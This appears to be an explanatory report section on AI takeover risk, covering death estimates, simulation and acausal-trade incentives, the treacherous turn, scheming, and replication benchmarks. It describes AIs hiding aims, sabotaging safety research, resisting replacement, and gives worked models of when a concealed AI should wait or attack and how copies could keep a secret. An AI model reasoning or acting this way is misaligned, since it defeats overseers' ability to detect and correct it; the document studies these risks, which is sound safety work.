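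Counting the pairs of species that coexist tells us very little about whether a misaligned AI would let people live. Most pairs of species never meet, and in most that do, neither could wipe out the other. We also see only the pairs in which both have survived. Suppose we had records of 100,000 pairs, and both species had survived in 99.9% of them. If one species could remake the other's habitat in only 100 pairs, and the weaker species had died out in all of those, the records would suggest that an AI able to remake our habitat would be a grave danger to us, despite the high overall rate of survival.

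A weaker creature can survive because a stronger one needs it. Predators spare cleaner fish because they cannot clean their own teeth or make a tool to do it. An AI might need people in a similar way at first, but it could design replacements for them. Being useful also doesn't guarantee a good life. Cattle are useful to us and extremely numerous, but we decide where they live and when they die.

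Animals that avoid competing with each other are a more hopeful comparison, because machines don't need the air and water that people do. An AI might even prefer the asteroids to Earth, where moisture and oxygen make metal rust. But animals that divide up a habitat usually do so because competing would harm both. If the AI could use both the asteroids and Earth, it would need a reason to take only the asteroids.

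If the AI merely ignored us, we would be safe only where its activities did not reach. People have no reason to harm worms on the deep sea floor and rarely do, but mining there would kill many of them. An AI whose industry heated the whole planet would endanger people everywhere.

Humans are the closest comparison, since we transform our surroundings faster than other animals can adapt. We have driven many species to extinction, usually without meaning to, but most wild mammal species still exist. Some survive because people protect them, and others because we haven't yet found a use for the places where they live. Only the first reason would reassure us about an AI that kept expanding, and it depends on whether the AI would care about us.

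### Payment from outside

Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for AIs to read. In it, he appeals to a hostile AI's self-interest by giving several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. The strangest reasons of this kind depend on someone outside the Earth who would reward the AI for sparing us.

The simplest possibility is that the AI eventually meets aliens who care about us. If it wanted paperclips, they could offer it paperclips in exchange for living humans. The AI would then have a reason to keep people alive in case such a trade became possible, even if it didn't care about them itself.

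Soares doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the AI might just scan people's brains and store the data, which it could still sell after killing everyone. The aliens might bring the people back and give them somewhere to live, which would be better than nothing. The AI would have more reason to keep us alive if the aliens would pay only for people who had never been harmed, but it would have to know this before it met them.

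The outsiders might not need to meet the AI. In what philosophers call acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act accordingly. Suppose humanity could either succeed or fail at building an AI that shares its values. People who succeeded could decide to make some paperclips, provided that a paperclip-making AI would have spared them if they had failed. An AI that had taken over might predict this and spare people so that paperclips are made in the world where humanity succeeded, which it can never visit. It would do this only if it cared about what happens in such worlds and believed that its own choice was connected to what people do there.

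In another version, a civilisation that has survived could run simulated worlds in which an AI appears to have defeated humanity, and give real resources to the AIs that spare their simulated people. An AI that had really won could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007. Bostrom later discussed it briefly in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture".

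Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability s that it is in such a simulation. If it is, it gets a reward r for sparing people. If it isn't, sparing them costs it c. Leaving other considerations aside, it should spare them when

s × r > (1 − s) × c.

If the reward for sparing people is a millionth of a universe and sparing them takes a billionth, the AI needs to think it has at least about a 0.1% chance of getting the reward. If sparing them takes only a trillionth, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. Christiano thinks people would gladly give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, so a successful civilisation could perhaps offer such a reward.

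The main difficulty is that for every simulating civilisation that rewards AIs for sparing people, there might be another that rewards them for killing people or, as Soares suggests, for building giant gold obelisks. The AI has to add up all these possible rewards, and we don't know that the total favours us. Defenders of the idea can answer that civilisations that narrowly escaped being killed by their own AIs have an obvious motive to reward mercy, whereas it is hard to see who would reward building obelisks. That answer is reasonable, but it is a guess about civilisations that nobody has observed.

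If civilisations like ours almost never succeed in giving an AI good values, few will survive to run simulations or honour acausal bargains. As Habryka points out, these arguments that a misaligned AI might spare us therefore still depend on some chance of solving alignment. A superintelligence might also be able to tell a simulation from the real world, or might care only about the world it can see.

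The AI might also have a more ordinary suspicion, that its developers are testing it. Developers put AIs into artificial situations to see how they behave, so an AI that finds an easy chance to seize power might reasonably wonder whether the chance is real. This could make the AI cautious while people can still punish it. Once it controls every power station and army, it has much less reason to suspect a test, unless it believes its developers have simulated the whole world.

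All these outside incentives depend on how little the AI would lose by sparing people. If a race with a rival meant that sparing them would lose the AI 0.8% of what it values, a reward of a millionth of what it values would persuade it only if it were more than 99.98% sure that it was in a simulation. An AI that already had a slight preference for keeping people alive would not need a reward. Outside incentives would therefore change the outcome mainly for an AI that is patient, indifferent to people and willing to act on very speculative reasoning.

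## Estimates of how many would die if AI took over

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, has tried to quantify these arguments. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance that every human died, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die. Both figures assume a takeover happens. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely would multiply both by 0.2, which gives about a 5% chance of extinction from a takeover.

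### How the estimate fits together

Greenblatt adds the chances of extinction from three causes: 15% from the AIs' industry, 4% from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% from the takeover itself. The total is 24%, which he rounds up. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed is

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%.

The 15% for industry comes from guesses about motives. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they cared slightly or because somebody else would reward them for it. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient or in a race with rivals, or they might never get round to saving people, just as people and organisations hardly ever act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. So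 in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases, the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and it would be enough.

He also sees a 30% chance that the AI has a much larger motive, giving people's survival more than a thousandth of the weight. That would usually save people even if the AI was in a hurry, so he cuts the 20% to 15%. The motive is now enough in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of cases, which leaves 28% in which industry kills most people. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs might not want to build industry quickly.

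He doesn't explain why extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points, but one reading fits his numbers. He believes that industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive at all to prevent it, and he gives that a 15% chance. The other ten points would then cover cases where the AIs care too little to save most people but might still keep some in shelters while ruining the planet. He thinks sheltering people would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

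### Changing one number at a time

The table uses this reading and treats the three causes as independent, so it starts from 22% instead of 24%. It also scales Greenblatt's figures for partial deaths in proportion. He gives no figure for the average share of people that hostile aims would kill, so the table uses an assumed 7%.

| Change to Greenblatt's numbers | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
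|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of at least a small motive to spare people is 50%, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| The same chance is 35% | 68% | 80% |
| The same chance is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
| Chance that a small motive is not enough is 30%, not 15% | 22% | 55% |
| Chance of extinction from hostile aims is 8%, not 4% | 26% | 54% |
| Chance of extinction from the takeover itself is 25%, not 5% | 39% | 61% |

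The 85% affects the estimate far more than anything else. One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put this chance at no more than 10–15%. He argued that an AI would care about actual people only if its developers had mostly succeeded in giving it good goals, and that such an AI probably wouldn't take over. With his number, extinction is close to 90% likely. Even if only 60% of the cases in which industry kills most people ended in extinction, as in Greenblatt's own figures, the total would still be 53%.

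Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic himself. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, he puts the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at 35%. He puts the chance that trade would give them a sufficient reason at 75%, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

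1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%,

which is almost his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, since both depend on how common it is for minds to respect what existing creatures want. The proviso about trade lowers the figure further. He now puts extinction from industry at about 25%, which would raise the total in the table to 32%.

His estimate therefore depends heavily on trades with aliens or with civilisations the AI will never meet. Without these trades, only the 35% is left, and extinction becomes about 68% likely. The original 25% should not reassure anyone who finds them too speculative to count on.

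Another commenter doubts that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend even a small share of its resources on them. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples are worth 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to people. Greenblatt answers that he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that share could buy. He thinks people often have this sort of concern, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His answer clarifies what kind of caring would save us, but it is weak evidence that training would produce it.

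People also disagree about how likely the takeover itself is to cause extinction. One commenter considers this the most likely route to extinction by far, arguing that once an AI only a little smarter than humanity had enough robots, it could use an engineered virus to end any threat from people. Greenblatt replies that human coups kill surprisingly few people. He adds that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build up power gradually. The comparison with coups is weak, because their leaders usually need people to rule. His better argument is that even if killing 30% of people would help an AI win, killing 90% might add little to its chances.

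### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects a takeover attempt to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive.

He also thinks people would fight rather than let industry boil the oceans. Either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Deaths could rise suddenly once hospitals, power grids and armies failed, as they do when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or an army can no longer protect civilians from a genocidal enemy.

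These arguments make intermediate outcomes less likely but don't rule them out. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population, but not everyone. An AI that already controlled every weapon could also stop a rebellion without exterminating the rebels. A sharp split between few people dying and everyone dying doesn't determine the average share of people killed, since an even chance of losing nobody or everybody also gives 50%.

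Levin gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny number survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. These probabilities cover every future, including those with no AI takeover. He also estimates that if AI did take over, about 89% of people would die on average.

Levin doesn't state how likely a takeover is, but his other numbers imply it. If half of people die in the intermediate cases, the average over all futures is 29% + 4% = 33%. Getting 89% from this requires dividing by 37%, which is 29% plus 8%. Levin therefore seems to count a future as a takeover only if at least 1% of people die in it, which would put a bloodless takeover among his 63%.

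Greenblatt's 50% is an average over futures that include bloodless takeovers, which Levin's 89% leaves out. If 29 of Levin's 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, takeovers would have a probability of 66%, and the average share killed would be 33/66, or 50%. Without knowing how Levin would divide the 63%, we can't tell how much the two disagree about deaths.

Levin gives one more reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how he counts. He says that AIs that defy people today are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona, rather than carefully working out what would serve their goals. If more powerful AIs were like this, one of them might kill us even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. The argument that sparing people takes only a billionth of an AI's resources is reassuring only about AIs that sensibly weigh what they would gain and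 lose.

### Billions of deaths and certain extinction

In his comments on Soares's post, Christiano wrote that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. This is not an estimate of extinction, since two billion deaths, a quarter of humanity, would count. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22%, and the chance that a takeover would happen and kill most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 11%. These figures again imply that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people in that period.

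His view is close to Greenblatt's. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people and an 8% chance that hostile aims do. If these are independent, neither happens in 69% of cases. If the takeover itself killed billions in 28% of those cases, the total chance of billions of deaths would reach 50%. That rate is roughly what one would expect from his guess that takeovers kill a quarter of people on average.

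Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that their prediction of extinction is not hyperbole. The prediction is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, not on a takeover, so it combines two claims, that such an AI would take over and that the takeover would kill everyone. Anyone who is 95% sure of the combination must be at least 95% sure of each claim. Someone who agreed with them that a takeover was certain, but accepted Greenblatt's figures for what would follow, would put the chance of extinction at 25%.

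| Estimate | What would happen | Probability or share | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Everyone dies | 25% | Takeover |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people killed | 50% | Takeover |
| Levin | Everyone dies, or nearly everyone | 29% | Nothing |
| Levin | Average share of people killed | 89% | Takeover, apparently excluding bloodless ones |
| Christiano | Billions die | About 50% | Takeover |
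| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Nearly certain | Superintelligence built with present methods |

Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over the 85% chance that an AI would care slightly about humans. Soares replied to Greenblatt that any weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that he doubted AIs were likely to keep copies of people to sell to aliens. Christiano also disagrees with Soares about this chance. He could imagine putting it as low as 50%, but not at 10%.

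Greenblatt and Christiano differ more over why a small motive might fail. Christiano worries most about AIs fighting each other, so his estimate would presumably be higher than Greenblatt's 20%. Christiano and Levin disagree about whether billions could die while billions lived. Levin's biggest disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares comes at an earlier step in the argument, since he gives a 63% chance to futures in which hardly anyone dies.

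No AI has ever taken over, so none of these numbers is based on a record of past cases. Nobody can check them the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on a quarter of the days given a 25% chance of rain. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and left out a detailed discussion of the reasons behind the 85% because he ran out of time. Christiano says his answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Splitting an estimate into parts helps people find out what they disagree about, but it doesn't make the parts more reliable.

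### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt thinks most people should probably act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. His reason is that humanity would lose control of its future in a takeover however many people died.

How much the chance of extinction matters depends on how bad it would be to live under AI rule. Suppose a future that people control is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing. If living under AI rule is worth 5, a takeover with a 10% chance of extinction loses 95.5 on average, and one with a 90% chance loses 99.5. That difference is too small to affect many decisions. If living under AI rule is worth 80, the losses are 28 and 92, and preventing the deadlier takeover is worth more than three times as much effort.

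People disagree about whether an AI takeover that kills no one counts as doom. One answer in *quick polls on agi doom*, an online survey, says it does if it prevents people from settling space, even though human welfare would rise rapidly, on the grounds that the long-term future would lose much of its value. But about 80% of the 21 people who defined "doom" in the survey did not include disempowerment.

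The number of people a takeover would kill can also determine whether pausing AI development is worthwhile for someone who cares only about people now alive. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all these deaths, a one-year pause would mean losing that 0.75%. If the pause also made a takeover one percentage point less likely, it would save 0.9% of the population on average if a takeover would kill 90% of people, but only 0.25% if a takeover would kill 25%. The pause would therefore save more lives than it lost in the first case, but not in the second.

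Other policies make sense only if people might survive a takeover. Greenblatt mentions measures that could prevent deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping AIs from eventually taking over. These would achieve little if the final takeover killed everyone soon afterwards. A government losing to an AI might be justified in starting a nuclear war for a small chance of victory if defeat meant extinction, but this would be much harder to justify if most people would survive defeat.

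A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, telling them it is could win their support for a policy they would otherwise reject. Soares replied that he doubts most people would have such narrow preferences if they thought about it. Even if he is right, people need an honest estimate of the chance of death to decide for themselves how much it matters.

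## When an AI would hide its aims from people

An AI that plans to take over has a reason to hide its plan while people can still stop it, because the plan fails if the developers switch the AI off first. This is true regardless of how many people the takeover would kill.

An AI hides its aims only if it conceals them deliberately, so it isn't hiding them if people simply can't work them out from the numbers inside it. It might hide its aims until it has a good opportunity to act on them, or hide them permanently, in which case it may never harm anyone. People who warn about AI takeover usually have temporary concealment in mind, but an AI with modest aims or little chance of taking over could stay hidden for good.

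### The treacherous turn

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), also available online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes an AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, and military robots do less unintended damage, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better the smarter it gets, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. The safety record was accurate, but it came entirely from AIs too weak to gain anything by attacking.

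A treacherous turn doesn't have to follow a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If nobody can stop it by then, it never needs to hide anything. Otherwise it hides the idea until it is stronger. Tests for deception in the earlier years would have found nothing, because the AI wasn't yet deceiving anyone.

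The AI that hides its aims need not be the one that later acts on them. Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept its own shutdown if it expected its engineers to build another AI with a similar goal.

### What scheming requires

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asks whether training would produce an AI that hides its aims. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. An AI that lies only to get a higher score isn't a schemer, though it may still be dangerous.

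Training rewards an AI for what happens over a limited period, which Carlsmith calls an episode. An AI that cares only about the episode has no reason to hide its aims now and pursue them later, so a schemer needs longer-range goals. He thinks such goals could arise because goals may not come with time limits by default, and because companies will want AIs to work on long projects, such as making money over the next year. But training penalises a long-range goal whenever it leads the AI to do worse during the episode for the sake of something later, and developers can search for such cases.

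*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* adds another reason for doubt. DeepSeek r1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, knew a lot about AI training and had room to make long plans, but its written reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of scheming. The post attributes this to the model having learned most of what it knows from human text, since people who try very hard to solve maths problems are hardly ever plotting to seize power. It argues that training on rewards then added only a few megabytes of information to a model that takes up terabytes, too little to replace a mostly harmless human way of thinking with an alien one. The author lowered their estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs that can speed up safety research tenfold. This argument is weaker for AIs that developers train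 on much longer projects, and the post allows that stranger training methods could change this conclusion.

A schemer must also know that it is an AI in training, what the training rewards and roughly how the world works. Carlsmith expects AIs that do real work on the internet to know this, because the knowledge is useful to them and easy to find.

Finally, the AI must believe that behaving well now will bring it more power later. This is true only if its goal survives training. Carlsmith imagines that he could earn a fortune for his favourite charity by stacking bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine continually adjusted his brain to make him better at it. He might come out obsessed with bricks, or at least favouring different charities. An AI that behaves well to protect its goal might lose the goal in the same way. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with identifying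 a further difficulty. Once an AI behaves perfectly in training whatever its long-range goal is, training does not hold its particular goal in place, so the goal could drift.

The opportunity also has to come soon enough to serve the AI's goals. An AI that wants gold coins over the next six months won't scheme for a chance to escape a year from now.

Carlsmith worries about scheming mainly because so many goals could lead to it. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples or happiness for all time would have the same reason to behave well in training, whereas few goals lead to such good behaviour for its own sake. Like the theorems about power, this argument counts possible goals, and Carlsmith gives it only limited weight. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that he probably ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise favour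 AIs that don't scheme, for instance because a schemer puts effort into plotting that it could have put into the task.

He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI developed with ordinary methods that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut". Since he assumes the AI understands its situation, his remaining doubt is about whether it would have long-range goals and whether waiting would serve them.

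### A model of waiting

Suppose an AI could try to take over now and would succeed with probability p0. If it waits a year, there is a probability h that people discover its aims and it loses its chance. If they don't, it tries then and succeeds with probability p1. An AI that cares only about succeeding should wait when

(1 − h) × p1 > p0.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success if it acts now (p0) and a 70% chance if it waits without being discovered (p1). If the risk of discovery (h) is 20%, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance, so it waits. If the risk is 30%, waiting gives it only a 49% chance, so it acts now. It is indifferent when h = 1 − p0/p1, or about 29%.

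In the model, whether an AI should wait depends only on the risk of discovery and the ratio of its chance of winning now to its chance later. An AI whose chance would rise from 1% to 10% in a year should wait unless the risk of discovery is above 90%, because it gives up almost nothing by waiting. An AI whose chance would rise from 95% to 99% should act now if the risk is above about 4%. Weak AIs that are improving fast therefore have the most reason to hide. An AI should act once the risk of discovery lowers its chance of winning more than further delay raises it, even if it is not yet sure to win.

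The same calculation works over several years. Suppose the AI's chance of success is 50% now, 70% after one year, 80% after two and 85% after three. The table gives its overall chance of success after accounting for the risk that people discover it first.

| Risk of discovery each year | Act now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 69% | 78% | 82% |
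| 10% | 50% | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| 20% | 50% | 56% | 51% | 44% |
| 30% | 50% | 49% | 39% | 29% |

If the risk of being caught is 10%, the AI should wait two years before attacking. At 20% it should wait one year, and at 30% it should not wait at all. Developers who get better at catching hidden aims therefore make waiting less attractive, which could lead an AI to attack sooner, though the attack would also be less likely to succeed.

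### Never acting

The model so far leaves out the option of never trying to take over. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI, discovery or defeat be worth 0, and staying quiet for good be worth q. With a 20% risk of discovery, the AI's expected value is 0.5 if it acts now and 0.56 if it waits a year to act, so staying quiet for good is better if q is above 0.56.

The value of q depends mostly on the AI's goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and could make a million quietly or a billion after a takeover, has a q of 0.001, so it will gamble on a takeover. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips has a q of almost 1. Carlsmith also mentions AIs that might be content to escape and roam an internet that people still control.

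Staying hidden is also risky if the AI has to keep doing it. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 and each year in hiding is worth 0.01. If the risk of discovery is 20% a year, the AI stays hidden for five years on average, which is worth 0.05. If the risk is 2%, it stays hidden for fifty years on average, which is worth 0.5, the same as acting now but less than waiting a year and then acting. At 1%, the average is a century, which is worth 1, more than any uncertain takeover attempt. Lasting concealment therefore suits an AI that is very hard to find, or one that can get what it wants before anyone finds it.

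Hiding its aims also suits an AI that has no realistic chance of taking over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional example set in 2028. The AI wants to dominate the future but knows that a takeover attempt would fail, so it never makes one. It does most of the work people give it and quietly sabotages some safety research. In December a more capable AI, also misaligned, goes into use, and AIs eventually take over.

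### Pressure to act early

An AI that waits faces risks besides discovery. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change its goal. If the AI has an odd goal, a successor with a different odd goal may be no better for it than defeat. The developers might also abandon the model because a better one has appeared, or because the company's board has fired its chief executive.

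These risks multiply. Suppose that in a year there is a 10% chance of discovery and a 15% chance that a newer model replaces the AI, and that the AI values success 10% less if it comes a year later. Waiting is now worth

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48,

so the AI should act now, although none of these drawbacks would be enough on its own.

Competition from other AIs can also give an AI reason to act early. Carlsmith describes an AI at a second-rank company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. It could wait and join in, but by then many AIs with different goals would be competing for power, and it might get only a small share or nothing. If it expected to get half the power after a victory, a 70% chance of winning next year would be worth 0.35 to it, less than the 0.5 it would get from a 50% chance of taking everything now.

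If such pressures are strong, people might face attacks from AIs much less capable than the ones in Bostrom's story. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover could still be worse than people at many mental tasks. Its attempt would be more likely to fail and would warn everyone else, which would be fairly good news. One reader of the post doubted that such a crude AI would time its attack rationally, and expected some AIs to attack too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason quite well. If the first reader is right, the model describes AIs in general better than it predicts what any one AI will do.

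The prospect of being replaced gives an AI reason to attack early only if it has something to gain from attacking. The AI in Redwood's story expects to be obsolete within months, but an attack is so unlikely to succeed that it gains more from helping its successor. Helping is worthwhile only if the successor shares its goals or would reward it. Carlsmith thinks two AIs from similar training would at least resemble each other more than either resembles a human. Redwood is more doubtful, since an AI that cares specifically about its own future gains nothing from a successor that likewise cares about its own, and the two can't make a deal before the successor exists.

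### Reasons to be honest

An AI with poor prospects might do better by telling people the truth. Redwood proposes that developers offer such an AI something it wants in return for revealing its misalignment, stopping any sabotage and helping to make later AIs safe. The developers would pay money into a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and the foundation would hold most of it until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

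Suppose the early AI can't win by itself, but its successor has a 30% chance of taking over and, if it does, a 10% chance of serving the early AI's goals. Staying silent is then worth 3% of a victory to the early AI. If it thinks people are 50% likely to keep their word, it should accept any offer worth more than 6% of a victory. With the same trust in people, the AI in the waiting model, which has a 56% chance of winning if it hides for a year, would need an offer worth 112% of a victory. Such deals therefore work best with AIs that are still weak, and Redwood aims its proposal at AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

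People have an advantage over the later AI as trading partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly. But an AI that reveals its aims to people does so before it knows whether they will give it anything in return. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes three types of obstacle that could each undermine some deals, and concludes that none of them rules out all deals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones.

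An AI with modest ambitions is more likely to be honest about them. If it wants only 32 paperclips, it could ask for them. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that an AI less powerful than the rest of the world combined would usually look for ways to get what it wants without a violent takeover, and that these would often involve admitting that its values differ from people's. This is plausible if the AI expects a fair hearing, but it has much less reason to admit to an unwanted goal if it expects its developers to retrain it as soon as it does.

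Developers might also train an AI to be honest even when lying would serve its goals, but a dislike of deception isn't enough. In the first example, waiting raised the AI's chance of success from 50% to 56%. If it disliked a year of lying more than it valued the extra six percentage points, it would stop waiting, but it might then attack at once unless it also disliked seizing power. A good character doesn't guarantee openness either. Carlsmith observes that "good people sometimes scheme". Someone who hides refugees from a murderous government lies for good reasons, and an AI with strong moral views might deceive developers whose plans it thought were wrong. Developers who want openness therefore have to train for it specifically.

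### One secret and many copies

A company may run millions of copies of the same AI, and all of them would have to keep the secret. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of revealing the plan. That makes 3.65 billion conversations a year, and the chance that none reveals it is about 2.6%. The yearly chance of exposure, h in the waiting model, would then be about 97%, so the AI would wait only if a year's delay made success nearly forty times as likely.

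This seems like a serious problem for a plan that takes years, but the calculation assumes that the copies slip independently. They run the same software, so if one copy reliably keeps quiet in a certain kind of conversation, the others probably will too. A slip would also expose the plan only if people noticed it and believed it. Chatbots make things up often enough that people could mistake a true confession for another invention.

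Redwood also mentions that an AI might be fragmented, scheming in some contexts but not in others. The copies that don't scheme might give the plan away if they knew about it. An AI like this would find it hard to stick to any long-term plan, and for the same reason it might not be able to keep a deal with people.

### Whether good behaviour can reassure us

If a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak, it is hard to see how good behaviour could show that an AI is safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the law lecturer John Danaher compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to an argument in the philosophy of religion. A deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it seems to suffer for no purpose, and some philosophers count such cases as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons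 we can't understand, so suffering that seems pointless may not be. Danaher argues that Bostrom similarly rejects the inference that an AI is safe if it seems safe.

Danaher adds that an AI could hide its intelligence as well as its aims, so Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been biding its time. He thinks we could either call this absurd and give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, or accept it, in which case we should be even more worried than Bostrom and shut down all AI research.

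Good behaviour in tests is evidence that an AI is safe, but only up to a point. Suppose that before any tests we think an AI is 50% likely to be well-meaning, 25% likely to be misaligned in a way that tests would reveal, and 25% likely to be misaligned and hiding it. If the AI passes every test, we can rule out the second possibility, which leaves a 67% chance that it is well-meaning and a 33% chance that it is hiding misalignment. The chance that it is hiding misalignment has risen from 25% to 33%, but the total chance that it is misaligned has fallen from 50% to 33%. More tests that both remaining kinds of AI would pass can't lower it any further.

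To lower the probability that a well-behaved AI is scheming, we need evidence that would differ between a schemer and an honest AI. We can get some by checking the premises of the argument for scheming. Watson had no long-range goals and no understanding of its own situation, so we had good grounds for thinking that it wasn't plotting, however well it behaved. For a more capable AI, researchers could study whether behaving well in training really protects an AI's goals. If the goals nearly always changed anyway, one of Carlsmith's main reasons for expecting schemers would be much weaker. Tools that showed what an AI was thinking would help more, if they worked even on an AI that knew about them.

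A lack of clumsy schemers would also count against the theory. If some AIs misjudge when to act, or lie before they are good at it, we should catch a few. Suppose a quarter of all models scheme and one schemer in ten gives itself away. The chance that none of a hundred independently trained models would give itself away is then 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. Bostrom, whom Danaher quotes, expects only a brief moment between an AI first thinking of deception and hiding that thought. But his claim is about a very capable AI. Someone who thinks schemers never give themselves away still has to explain how AIs became expert liars without first being poor ones. The argument is weaker if the models share training methods. Experimenters have also already induced some scheming by putting models under artificial pressure.

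Some researchers have said in advance what would change their minds. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates numerically how much various findings, such as catching AIs in different kinds of bad behaviour, would change his views. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* contains six predictions with probabilities. One, at 75%, is that ordinary training on rewards would not remove scheming from a model like DeepSeek r1 if it started out as a schemer. If that is right, developers can't count on later training to correct a bad start, and the model's good behaviour depends on its having started with harmless habits of thought.

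*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The developer would have the burden of proof, and would have to show that the AI lacks something it needs to scheme, or that it couldn't do much harm even if it did scheme.

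## What present AI systems have done

No AI has tried to take over the world. But researchers have measured some of the skills a takeover would need, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked another company's computers without permission. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through a long task by itself.

### Copying itself to other computers

An AI could escape its developers only by copying itself to computers they don't control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for the skills this requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, the institute's benchmark for these skills. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

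The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computers to run them on, installing the copy and keeping it running. For example, a model may have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud company. The best models did well at obtaining money and computers but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

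A 60% average can therefore go with a low chance of completing all four stages. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages, 40% of the time at the third and 20% at the fourth. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing them all is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 6.5%.

Ten independent attempts would still give the AI nearly an even chance of succeeding at least once, so a lot depends on whether people notice the first failure.

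UK AISI ran the RepliBench tests in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors. A model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't copy itself without help, but a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself unprompted.

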